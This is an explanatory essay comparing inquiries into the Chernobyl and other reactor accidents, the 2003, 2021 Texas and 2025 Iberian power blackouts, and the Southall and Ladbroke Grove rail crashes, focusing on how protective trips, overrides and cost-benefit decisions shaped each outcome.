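Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps after a loss of outside electricity. The staff planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but the power fell unexpectedly to about 30 megawatts, and they could raise it only to 200. To do so they withdrew most of the control rods, because xenon had built up in the core.

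The rods had a dangerous flaw. Each had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs very few neutrons, fewer than water does, so reactivity rose in the lower part of the core while it fell at the top. The core was so large that its upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors.

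The test began at 01:23:04, and for the next half minute the instruments recorded no rise in power. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms indicated that the power was too high and rising too fast. The rods needed 18 seconds to go fully in, so if they moved at a steady speed, they had gone only about a sixth of the way by then, or 1.2 metres. The local surge in power boiled more water, which in this reactor added more reactivity. Fuel channels burst, and the rods jammed about halfway down.

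### What the second Chernobyl report changed

Many accounts of the Chernobyl accident blame the operators for switching off the reactor's protection. This version comes from Soviet experts, who presented it in Vienna in August 1986 without mentioning the flaw in the control rods. The IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety largely accepted it that year in its first report, INSAG-1. The group revised its view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, after two Soviet commissions released new information.

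| Account in 1986 | Revision in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Operators broke the rules by isolating the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had authority to approve this and did. It did not affect the accident |
| Operators disabled the trip for low water in the steam drums | They did not. A trip at a lower level stayed active |
| Operators blocked a turbine-related trip that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power. The trip might well have destroyed the reactor sooner |
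| Rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, although one should have |
| Operators left too little control-rod capacity in the core | They did, and this was more dangerous than the group had realized |

The last row refers to the operating reactivity margin, the absorbing effect of the rods still in the core, expressed as a number of standard rods. The minimum was 15, and calculations after the accident gave a value of 8. A low margin made boiling add more reactivity, and it left many rods at the top of their travel, where their first movement did harm. The operators knew the limit but thought it was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. No automatic trip depended on the margin, so the designers had left a vital protective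 function to operators who could barely observe the margin.

INSAG-7 still faults the operators. They changed the test plan on the spot, and they ran the reactor at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling isolated. The advisory group considered the isolation a sign that the operators took protection too lightly, even though the cooling would not have prevented the explosion.

Engineers at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania, had discovered in 1983 that inserting the rods could raise reactivity. The chief designer informed the other plants and announced restrictions on how far operators could withdraw the rods, but nobody imposed them. After the accident, Soviet engineers changed the rods' top position, sped up the shutdown and introduced a two-key system for bypassing the emergency protection.

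### Comparing the four events

| Event | Did the trip act? | Who overrode or bypassed what? | Was stopping the chain reaction enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes, in 8 seconds | Operators cut back the emergency cooling | No, because decay heat destroyed the core |
| Browns Ferry | Partly, until the fourth attempt | Operators bypassed the high-water trip so that they could try again | Yes, with normal cooling running |
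| Salem | No, on two occasions | Nobody. Operators tripped the reactor by hand | Yes, with cooling available |
| Chernobyl | Yes, but it raised reactivity first | Operators bypassed some protection, mostly with permission, and withdrew too many rods | The rods never stopped it |

These cases do not support a general rule for or against overrides. Reducing the cooling at Three Mile Island was disastrous, whereas the bypass at Browns Ferry was necessary for shutting down. The notorious bypasses at Chernobyl made little difference. The decisive mistake was withdrawing the rods too far, which no protective device prevented.

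Operators did best when the right action was simple and carried little risk. At Salem and Browns Ferry, a needless trip would have done little harm. The operators at Three Mile Island had to choose between too much water and too little, and the reading on their main instrument was misleading. At Chernobyl, pressing the shutdown button should have been as safe as at Salem, but the reactor's design made it more dangerous. Four events are too few to prove a pattern, but the difference fits the way designers already divide tasks. They let anyone start a simple trip but set stricter rules for ending emergency cooling.

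At Salem, the trip succeeded because there was a second coil of a different type. At Browns Ferry, the repeated trips all relied on the same pistons and drain, and the only truly different system, which used boron, was not used. Lochbaum argues that the repairs and inspections the NRC ordered after the two events did more for safety than 10 CFR 50.62, the later rule on failed scrams.

### What investigators can establish

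Investigators can usually reconstruct what happened if the instruments kept good records. At Three Mile Island, much of the evidence survived by luck, on a temporary data recorder that Babcock & Wilcox had installed for the plant's startup and never removed. At Browns Ferry, a computer logged the time of every trip and reset to the second, so the effect of the draining is fairly certain, though the source of the water is not.

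The Chernobyl records were poorer. The main recording program did not log power or reactivity, and it stopped three times in the last hour. One of the Soviet commissions, chaired by Nikolai Shteynberg, used calculations to fill the gaps. In one calculation, the number of critically damaged fuel assemblies was either 5 or 40, depending on a 20 percent change in the assumed initial power distribution. An earlier Soviet study had compared 13 possible explanations with the records and found that only the effect of the rods was consistent with them. Shteynberg's commission adopted that explanation. INSAG-7 more cautiously calls the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and leaves open what started the surge.

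The commission also could not determine why the operator pressed the button. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the control room was calm and the staff wanted to shut the reactor down after finishing their work. Dyatlov had gone to prison over the accident and had a motive to blame the designers. But the records show no rise in power or other emergency before the button was pressed, which fits his account better than the idea that the operators were reacting to a runaway reactor.

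Physical evidence can take years to obtain. The Kemeny Commission reported an estimate that at most a few tons of fuel had liquefied at Three Mile Island, but warned that nobody would know how much had until workers could examine the core. When they did, they found that about half of it had melted.

Claims about what would have happened otherwise need more care than accounts of what did happen. The claim that full injection would have saved the reactor at Three Mile Island is strong, because the pumps were already running and could supply far more water than was escaping. INSAG-1 similarly claimed that the blocked trip would have saved the reactor at Chernobyl, but that claim no longer held once the group learned how the control rods behaved.

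Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people descriptions of unfamiliar events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told judged that ending more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

After Salem, NRC staff first concluded that the control room indicators were good enough for operators to recognize the failed trip immediately. Tests then showed that a signal lasting less than a hundredth of a second could light the same alarm without fully starting the protection system, so the operators had some reason to doubt the alarm. The staff eventually judged the operators' 25-second response reasonable, given their poor training and procedures.

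The people who received the warnings about Davis-Besse are harder to excuse on the grounds that the danger was clear only in hindsight. Engineers in three organizations had independently identified the problem before the accident at Three Mile Island, and one had described the likely consequences at full power. But the Kemeny Commission did not compare these warnings with the others that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC received in those years, so we can't tell from its report how much they stood out.

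An inquiry also starts from an accident, so it is a poor guide to how often the same decision turns out well. Before 1979, operators had stopped many unneeded injections of emergency coolant without harming a reactor, and no presidential commission examined those decisions.

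## Inquiries into power blackouts

A power grid can collapse even when every relay works as its owner intended. Each relay protects one line, transformer or generator, and disconnecting that equipment changes the conditions for the rest of the grid.

### How a cascade spreads

Suppose four similar lines carry power into a city, each loaded to 70 percent of its rating. If one trips, its share moves to the other three, raising their loads to 93 percent. If a second trips, the loads on the last two rise to 140 percent. Real networks divide the flow less evenly, but each trip still shifts load onto the remaining lines and can overload them.

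An overloaded line heats up and sags over many minutes until it touches a tree or an operator reduces the load. Its relays may act much sooner, because heavy load lowers the impedance that a distance relay measures, as a fault does. On a 345-kilovolt line carrying 1,000 amps, the relay calculates about 200 ohms. If the current doubles and the voltage drops by a tenth, the result falls to about 90 ohms. A backup element (zone 3) set to reach 100 ohms would then trip the line within a second or two, even though it has no fault. Real relays also measure the angle between voltage and current, which helps them distinguish load from faults, but not in every case.

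On 9 November 1965, near Niagara Falls, the load on one of five lines to Toronto exceeded a backup relay's setting, which the operators did not know. The relay tripped the line, and the other four tripped within 2.5 seconds. The disturbance cut power to about 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States, some of them for 13 hours. Utilities in the region then adopted automatic load shedding.

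### The Northeast blackout of 2003

Starting at 15:05 on 14 August 2003, three 345-kilovolt lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees and tripped one after another, though none was carrying more than its rating. A crew was cutting back trees three spans from one of the three places. The alarm system of FirstEnergy, the local utility, had stopped working at 14:14, and its operators did not realize how weak their network had become. Smaller lines took over the load and began to fail too.

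At 16:05:57, a backup relay tripped the Sammis-Star line, the last 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio from the south-east. The relay operated as designed, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found no fault on the line at the time. The current was above the emergency rating, the voltage was low, and the line was carrying almost ten times as much reactive power as earlier in the day. Reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work, and a lot of it makes load more closely resemble a fault in a relay's measurements.

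| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips |
| 16:08:59 to 16:09:06 | Two more major Ohio lines trip, and power swings through New York and Ontario towards Michigan |
| 16:10:38 | The last major line from Cleveland to Pennsylvania trips. Power rushes around the other side of Lake Erie, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan peaks at 3,700 megawatts |
| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
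| By 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants are out of service |

The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

In the first five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays that utilities had set to reach just as far. The Task Force concluded that these relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, though they did not cause it. Without them, each line might have carried its overload for up to 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something. One smaller line had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating. The extra time might have allowed operators or automatic equipment to disconnect enough customers to save the rest.

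The operators probably would not have used the extra time, since they had shed no load in the hour after the first line tripped. Automatic equipment is a more convincing remedy. The Task Force estimated that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star trip might have prevented the cascade, but the area had no equipment to shed load automatically when voltage was low.

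It did have relays to shed load when frequency was low, as did the rest of the region. These disconnected roughly 25,000 megawatts, but only after the grid had started to break into islands. By then power was swinging so violently between regions that even a perfect match of supply and demand might not have held.

Generator trips made it harder to restore the balance between supply and demand. Some generators tripped on low voltage when it was still at 90 percent of normal or higher, although the investigators saw no need for a setting above 80 percent. Others tripped on low frequency before load shedding had finished. The owners of 40 percent of the lost generators gave no useful information about why the units had tripped, so nobody knows how many of those trips were necessary.

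Other trips that afternoon limited the damage by separating parts of the grid without an operator's order. The lines between Pennsylvania and New York disconnected, cutting the unstable area off from the rest of the eastern grid, which stayed in service. Most of New England also separated and kept its power.

### The rules on relay settings

Reliability standards were voluntary in 2003. In 2005, Congress passed a law that allowed regulators to make them mandatory, as the Task Force had urged. One of the resulting standards, PRC-023, which regulators approved in 2010, covers relays like the one on the Sammis–Star line. In its basic form, it requires that relays not trip when a line carries 150 percent of its highest seasonal rating, even if voltage has dropped to 85 percent of normal.

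If the 345-kilovolt line in the earlier example is rated at 1,500 amps, the relay must tolerate 2,250 amps at 85 percent voltage, or about 75 ohms, again ignoring the angle. A relay that trips at 100 ohms would break the rule, so the owner would have to shorten its reach or change the shape of its tripping zone to exclude ordinary load. Either change would make the relay a weaker backup for distant faults.

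The eastern grid has had no comparable blackout since. Utilities also improved their tree cutting, operator training and monitoring after 2003, so the relay rule is only part of the reason.

### Nine minutes in Texas

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, the people running the Texas power grid had limited time to act before automatic equipment did. Extreme cold was shutting down power plants across the state faster than the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), could reduce demand. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of a joint investigation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, reconstructs the night almost minute by minute.

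| Time | Frequency (hertz) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | 59.94 | ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect 1,000 megawatts of customers |
| 01:45 | 59.82 | ERCOT orders another 1,000 megawatts, while five generators totalling 1,712 megawatts are failing |
| 01:50 | 59.50 | ERCOT orders another 3,000 megawatts |
| 01:51 | Below 59.40 | A nine-minute timer starts on many generators |
| 01:54 | 59.30 | Frequency reaches its lowest point |
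| 01:55 | 59.31, then above 59.40 | ERCOT orders another 3,500 megawatts. Frequency recovers enough to stop the timer |
| 02:00 | Rising | ERCOT orders 2,000 megawatts more, for a total of 10,500 |

Relays that protect generators from running too long at low frequency were set to trip them after nine minutes below 59.4 hertz. Frequency on the Texas grid stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Had it stayed there for another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have tripped, potentially blacking out the whole grid.

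Automatic load shedding was set to begin at 59.3 hertz. The frequency bottomed out at 59.304, so only about 276 megawatts disconnected automatically, from relays with settings very close to that level. For those four minutes, the frequency was low enough to keep the generators' shutdown timers running but too high for the automatic scheme to disconnect customers. People had to order any further disconnections, and the utilities needed time to carry out each order.

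If the operators had failed, the automatic scheme would have been the last defence. Bill Magness (2021), ERCOT's chief executive, told Congress in *Response to Post-Hearing Questions* that "it is not clear" that the scheme would have protected the grid from further collapse. His doubt is reasonable because the generators on the timer were producing about 28 percent of the grid's power, and the scheme had to cover at least 25 percent of its load. Nearly every block would have had to work, on a grid that was already unstable. FERC and NERC add that shedding so much load at once could have pushed voltage or frequency too high and tripped still more generators. They did not run the detailed simulation needed to settle the question.

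Disconnecting customers by hand also weakened the automatic defence. The cuts reached 20,000 megawatts that evening, and utilities ran out of other circuits. They then disconnected some that they were supposed to reserve for automatic shedding, which left less load for the automatic system to shed. Some cuts also hit gas wells and processing plants that supplied fuel to power stations, because the owners of those wells and plants had not registered them as critical.

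The outages kept the grid from collapsing, but more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died, most of them in connection with the outages, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Magness estimated that a complete blackout would have left everyone without grid power for several days to several weeks. Shedding load was the right decision, but the resulting state, though safe for the generators, was deadly for some customers.

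### The overvoltage in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. The panel's factual report of October 2025 established the sequence of events, and its final report of March 2026 analysed the causes. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), this was the first blackout in continental Europe to involve generators disconnecting in a cascade as voltage rose.

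Voltage depends largely on reactive power. Equipment that supplies reactive power, including lightly loaded transmission lines, raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. In the half hour before the collapse, operators had damped two episodes of oscillation by cutting exports to France and reconnecting lines, but these measures left the lines more lightly loaded and so raised the voltage.

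Most Spanish wind and solar plants could not help control the voltage, because they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 units of power absorbs only 10 when its output halves, and the voltage rises whether or not the grid can tolerate it. Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts.

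| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage and disconnects 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar power disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe, and frequency falls |
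| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants tripped. Some rooftop solar systems also disconnected. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal lost 5,900.

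Load shedding could not stop this. While Spain was still synchronized with the rest of Europe, the frequency did not trigger the relays. When it did fall, they disconnected customers as designed, but the original problem was too much voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage by lightening the load on the lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel also simulated a grid with more inertia and found that it would still have lost synchronization.

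Spain's voltage was above 110 percent of nominal for only 16 seconds, according to an excerpt from the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). Europe's system for classifying incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so it did not count this overvoltage, which blacked out two countries.

### Premature trips and correct ones

The panel found that some plants disconnected too early because their owners had set the overvoltage protection to act below the level the rules allowed, or had left out the delay that would have let a short spike pass. The panel judged that load shedding and the other automatic defence plans in both countries had met their requirements.

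Many trips are harder to classify, because the normal voltage range in Spain's rules ended almost where dangerous voltage began. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt network at or below 420 kilovolts. Spain allowed up to 435 at times, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. A plant that tripped at 441 kilovolts would have made the collapse worse even though the rules allowed it to disconnect.

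The evidence is also incomplete. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout new expert panel report* reports significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says some plant owners said they did not record trips at all, which may limit the panel's conclusions.

The companies involved blame each other. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that some generation had tripped incorrectly and that other plants had broken the voltage-control rules. Its director of operations said there would have been no blackout "had conventional power plants done their job", according to Power Technology. Aelec, which represents the large utilities, says its members' plants stayed within the prescribed ranges. It commissioned a study, described by Strategic Energy Europe, that attributed the blackout to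 a shortage of conventional plants running in the south and to Red Eléctrica's own actions just before the collapse. The Spanish government's inquiry found fault with both sides, citing poor planning and premature disconnections (Giorgi, 2025, *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*).

The panel found problems on both sides. Several large conventional generators met their reactive-power targets less than the required 75 percent of the time, which supports part of Red Eléctrica's case. But the grid also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and staff had to switch them by hand. ENTSO-E's press-briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), show that about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators could not connect the rest in time. Red Eléctrica still denies any wrongdoing,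 according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The panel did not assign legal liability. One of its members came from Red Eléctrica, though experts from unaffected operators led it.

### Would fewer trips be safer?

The relays on Sammis–Star and at some Spanish power plants disconnected equipment that was in no immediate danger, and millions of people lost power. These events can make automatic trips seem to do more harm than good.

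But if nothing trips, excessive current can melt conductors and abnormal frequency can break turbine blades. A large transformer may take more than a year to replace. Generators that trip in time are available to restart the grid. Spain restored its transmission network in about 16 hours and Portugal in about 12, which would have been impossible with widespread damage. According to S&P Global (2021), Magness warned ERCOT's board that passing the nine-minute limit could have damaged generating units and significantly slowed restoration.

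Blackout inquiries, like those into reactor accidents, also leave out the many trips that isolate a fault without most customers noticing.

The stronger criticism is that several relays in 2003 were set to trip far too quickly for an overload. A relay should trip about as fast as the danger it guards against develops. A short circuit can destabilize a generator in a fifth of a second, so the relay has to act at once, but an overloaded line may allow 20 minutes. Tripping that line after one second removes nearly all the time available for a better response.

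### Coordination

Engineers can reduce the risk by planning protective settings together, so that devices act in an order that helps the whole grid. When frequency falls, for example, load shedding should finish before generators trip. In North America in 2003, the last step of load shedding was set just above 57.5 hertz, the frequency at which generators could disconnect to protect themselves. Plants that tripped above that frequency counteracted the load shedding. Texas had a similar but less obvious flaw, because the countdown to tripping its generators began at a higher frequency than load shedding did.

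Coordination is difficult because the settings belong to hundreds of companies, and each company pays for damage to its own equipment but bears only a small part of the cost of a blackout. Owners therefore have good reason to choose cautious settings even though these are bad for the grid. Regulators set limits for this reason, but they also need to check compliance, since some plants in Spain did not follow the limits there.

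### Ride-through requirements

A ride-through requirement means that a plant must stay connected through a disturbance of a given size for a given time. Under NERC's standard PRC-024, for example, a generator's voltage protection generally may not disconnect it during the first second at 110 percent of normal voltage, or the first 0.2 seconds at 117.5 percent. A newer standard, PRC-029, which FERC approved in 2025, requires wind, solar and battery plants to ride through disturbances, not just to set their relays to allow it. The European panel wants small solar installations to withstand high voltage as well. PJM expects similar rules for data centres in 2027, which would extend ride-through requirements to customers.

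Spain's voltage was above 110 percent for 16 seconds, so plants that waited one second would still have tripped unless something had lowered the voltage. The panel therefore also recommends that renewable plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage, that shunt reactors switch automatically, and that Spain keep to the 420-kilovolt limit. These measures improve control rather than protection, and they would probably have done more good than having plants wait. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

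### Wide-area protection

A relay normally acts on measurements from its own location, and in those measurements a distant overload can look like a distant fault. Wide-area protection combines measurements from many places, synchronized by satellite clocks, to recognize disturbances that no single relay can identify. It can then disconnect selected generators or customers, or split the grid along boundaries chosen in advance.

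The evidence for this remedy is mixed. NERC's investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, found that utilities had not consistently used the available protection technology to slow or stop a cascade. But the Task Force simulated schemes that would detect a coming cascade and split the grid at set points, and concluded that they would have been ineffective that day. One existing scheme, in New Brunswick, was meant to cut generation if the link to New England failed. The power surge triggered it while the link was intact, needlessly disconnecting 380 megawatts of generation.

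A scheme designed for one kind of emergency may not detect another, as with Spain's load shedding. Such a scheme also depends on communications. A fault in a central system can affect a whole region, whereas a badly set relay usually affects one line. Wide-area measurements are easier to justify as a warning system, and the European panel recommends more of them to detect oscillations.

The panel proposed that grid companies investigate every unexpected generator trip on ordinary days, when nothing else goes wrong. This is its cheapest proposal and may be among its most useful. A plant that disconnects too readily during a small voltage spike will probably do so during a large one, and it is much better to find the faulty setting when the rest of the grid can cover the loss.

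## Inquiries into the Southall and Ladbroke Grove rail crashes

In the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, some protective equipment acted when it did not need to. Two British rail crashes in the late 1990s had nearly the opposite cause. At Southall, the equipment that could have braked the train was switched off, and at Ladbroke Grove, the train's operator had never installed it.

A crash at Southall, in west London, killed seven people on 19 September 1997. Another killed 31 people on 5 October 1999 at Ladbroke Grove, a few miles away on the same main line out of Paddington station. In each case a driver passed a red signal. The Southall train had automatic train protection (ATP), although people often attribute both crashes to a lack of it.

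### Southall

The 10:32 from Swansea to London was an InterCity 125, a diesel express built to run at 125 mph (200 km/h). As it approached Southall, a freight train was crossing its path, so the express met two caution signals and then a red one. Its driver missed both cautions, apparently while packing his bag. He braked only when he saw the red signal, and the express hit the freight wagons.

By then he could not have stopped before the signal. A train travelling at 200 km/h that starts to brake one kilometre before a signal, at the rate of 0.9 metres per second squared used earlier, still passes it at about 130 km/h.

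The Automatic Warning System (AWS) should have sounded a horn in the cab at each caution signal and braked the train if the driver did not respond. But another driver had isolated it because it was faulty. The fault had appeared the evening before, and depot staff had not fixed it overnight. The express also had Automatic Train Protection (ATP) on board, which would have braked the train whether or not the driver was paying attention, but it was switched off.

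John Uff, who chaired the public inquiry, put the driver's inattention first among the causes in *The Southall Rail Accident Inquiry Report* (2000). He also blamed the operator, Great Western Trains, for its maintenance and its poor management of ATP. Railtrack, which owned the track and wrote the operating rules, had no rule against running an express normally with AWS isolated.

### How the rules let the train run

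British Rail, the state company that ran the railways until the 1990s, had been stricter about AWS in some respects. From April 1978, it barred trains from entering service with AWS isolated, except for multiple-unit trains in its Southern Region. It then began extending the rule to those trains, and had staff seal the isolating valve in the working position. A driver who found the seal missing and the valve closed had to turn the AWS back on and report it.

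A rule about entering service does not cover what to do when AWS fails later in the day. Stopping the train at once strands its passengers and blocks the line, so it is reasonable to let it continue for some distance, but it is hard to decide how far. The Southall express had almost completed its journey of about 190 miles from Swansea to London when it crashed.

An InterCity 125 has a driving cab at each end, so Great Western could instead have turned the train round to put the other cab's equipment in front. It could also have cancelled the train or sent a second person to watch the signals. Each option would have taken time or money, and no rule required the company to choose one. Nobody who heard about the fault took the train out of service.

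ATP was off for a different reason. British Rail had started ATP trials on two lines in the early 1990s, one of them Great Western's. The equipment was unreliable at first, and drivers needed extra training and regular practice to use it. Great Western continued to treat it as an experiment, so a train could run without it even if nothing was broken. AWS was then supposed to provide the remaining protection. Under the rules, the absence of each system was tolerable only on the assumption that something else would catch a mistake. On the day of the crash both were off, and the train depended entirely on the driver seeing the signals.

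A court fined Great Western £1.5 million in July 1999 for breaching health and safety law. A manslaughter charge against the company had failed because English law then required prosecutors to prove the guilt of a senior person who could be identified with the company, and no such person had decided to run that train without protection.

The criminal case also delayed the public inquiry. Its hearings began in September 1999, two years after the crash, and had been going for about two weeks when the trains collided at Ladbroke Grove.

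### Ladbroke Grove

A three-coach Thames Trains commuter train, a type known as a Turbo, left Paddington shortly after 8 a.m. Its driver, Michael Hodder, had qualified about two weeks earlier. The train passed a yellow caution signal and then a red one, SN109, at roughly 40 mph, and continued onto the line where a Great Western express was approaching. The trains collided almost head-on at a combined speed of about 130 mph, and both drivers died.

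AWS was working on the Turbo. The horn sounded at the yellow signal and again at SN109, and Hodder cancelled the warning each time. The horn is the same for yellow and red, so if he believed that SN109 was yellow, it gave him no reason to doubt that.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, thought Hodder had made a mistake of this kind. *Ladbroke Grove account*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Cullen's finding that Hodder did not know SN109 was red when he passed it. The signal was hard to read. It stood on a gantry with several others. A bridge and overhead electrical equipment hid parts of it on the approach, and the low morning sun was shining on it.

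Drivers had passed SN109 at red eight times in the six years before the crash, or about once every nine months. British drivers passed roughly 600 red signals a year at the time, and the network had at least 30,000 signals, so the average signal was passed at red at most once every 50 years. Railtrack knew the signal's record but did not carry out the visibility review that its own procedures called for. Thames Trains did not make sure that new drivers learned which signals drivers had often passed at red.

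The last defence was the signallers at a control centre in Slough. An alarm there showed that the Turbo had passed the red signal, but the signallers were used to drivers noticing the mistake and stopping by themselves. They had perhaps half a minute to decide that this driver would not stop, put the express's signals back to red and send an emergency radio message. They acted too late to prevent the collision.

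Thames Trains had considered ATP after one of its trains passed another red signal near Paddington in 1995, but a study found that fitting it to the fleet would cost more than the benefit. The study was open to challenge, but the company had at least made a decision. At Southall, the train ran without ATP even though the operator already had the equipment and had not decided to do without it on that journey.

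### What each train had

| Train | AWS | ATP | Could ATP on this train have prevented the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southall express, 1997 | On board, but isolated because of a fault | On board, but switched off | Yes. It would have braked for the red signal |
| Ladbroke Grove Turbo, 1999 | Working. The driver cancelled two warnings | None | Yes, for the same reason |
| Ladbroke Grove express, 1999 | Made no difference | On board, but not in operation | Almost certainly not. The express had clear signals until the last moments |

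The last row has caused some confusion. ATP enforces only the signals that apply to the train carrying it, so ATP on the Great Western express could not have stopped the Turbo from passing a red signal at Ladbroke Grove. WSWS (1999), a socialist news site, reported that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the safety regulator, had confirmed that the express's ATP was not operating. The site took this as a sign of the company's attitude to safety, and had some reason to, since a court had fined Great Western over Southall less than three months earlier. HSE wrote to the company about continuing to use its ATP.

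A working AWS would probably have prevented the Southall crash, because a horn at the first caution signal would have given the driver more than enough distance to stop. A better rule on isolated equipment would therefore have helped there. It would not have helped at Ladbroke Grove, where AWS worked but did not prevent the crash, and the train lacked the equipment it needed.

### The case against national ATP

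The industry had considered fitting ATP everywhere well before either crash. In December 1988, a wiring error at Clapham Junction caused a collision that killed 35 people. ATP would not have prevented it, but according to *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, Clapham and a crash at Purley in March 1989 helped prompt the industry and the government to consider the system. British Rail accepted the Clapham inquiry's recommendation to install ATP across the network and began the trials on the Great Western and Chiltern lines.

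By 1994, British Rail had concluded that a national automatic train protection (ATP) scheme would cost about £750 million, or about £14 million for each death prevented, counting a number of injuries as equivalent to one death. British Rail was normally prepared to spend around £2 million to prevent a death in a train accident. The government agreed in 1995 that the national scheme was not worth its cost.

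Dividing £750 million by £14 million gives about 54 lives, or roughly two a year if the equipment lasted 25 years. This rough calculation ignores running costs and the usual discounting of future benefits. Southall and Ladbroke Grove killed 38 people in 25 months, which made two a year look far too low.

The crashes are weaker evidence against the estimate than they appear, and it could have been roughly right even though they happened soon afterwards. If fatal crashes that ATP could prevent happened once every two years on average, the chance of at least two in a given 25 months would be about 28 percent. The number of deaths per crash also varies so much that one bad collision can kill as many people as would die in many average years.

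British law also requires an employer to reduce a risk even if the cost exceeds the benefit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. The law sets no fixed multiplier. If the limit were three times the benefit, it would be £6 million per death prevented, and the cost of national ATP would exceed that. ATP would fall within the limit only if the multiplier were seven or more.

### What the calculation left out

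Survivors and bereaved families objected to putting any price on lives. That objection is hard to defend as it stands, because a railway with a limited budget has to choose between ATP, stronger carriages, safer level crossings and much else. If it spends £14 million per life saved on one measure, people may die because that money wasn't available for another. The critics' arguments about what British Rail had counted were stronger.

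One omission was the wider effect of a disaster. The standard value of preventing a death does not cover the loss of confidence in the railway, the years of litigation or the closure of a main line that follow a crash that kills 31 people. Many people also consider one crash with 31 deaths worse than 31 separate fatal accidents. Whether public policy should reflect that preference is disputed, but leaving it out of the calculation amounts to deciding that it should not.

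The network-wide average also hid large differences between places. Fitting ATP to a quiet branch line costs a lot and prevents almost no accidents, but at a busy junction with a signal like SN109 it might easily be worth the price. The study for Thames Trains was more specific, but its conclusion was also against fitting ATP.

The calculation also did not apply to equipment already installed. British Rail had paid for the ATP on Great Western's expresses before 1997, and the cost of using it was mainly training and maintenance. To take invented figures, if keeping ATP working on a fleet cost £1 million a year and the fleet's share of the benefit was one life saved in ten years, the cost would be £10 million per life. If ATP could realistically be expected to prevent one crash like Southall in ten years, the cost would be about £1.4 million per life. Anyone defending the decision to leave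 the equipment off would have needed real figures, which the national estimate did not include.

### The cheaper substitute

When British Rail gave up national ATP, it started work on less expensive measures. The most important was the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train at selected signals. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* describes TPWS as a simple, cheap and quick way to fill the gap left by ATP.

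TPWS was cheap partly because Railtrack did not need to install it everywhere. After Ladbroke Grove, the government asked Sir David Davies, an engineer, to review train protection. In early 2000 he recommended that Railtrack install TPWS as planned at 12,000 critical signals and hazardous speed restrictions by the end of 2002, according to Railway Gazette.

The government had made TPWS compulsory in August 1999, two months before Ladbroke Grove. According to a minister's parliamentary answer (Hansard, 2002), the regulations required all trains and the whole network to have ATP where reasonably practicable, and TPWS otherwise, by the end of 2003. The minister cited the industry's estimate that TPWS would remove over 80 percent of the risk that ATP could prevent.

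That estimate made full ATP much harder to justify. If ATP costs £14 million per life saved when it removes all of a risk, it costs £70 million per life once TPWS has removed 80 percent of that risk, because only a fifth of the benefit remains. If TPWS removes only 60 percent, the figure is £35 million. If TPWS costs a third as much as ATP and delivers 80 percent of the benefit, it would cost £5.8 million per life, well below ATP but still above British Rail's usual limit.

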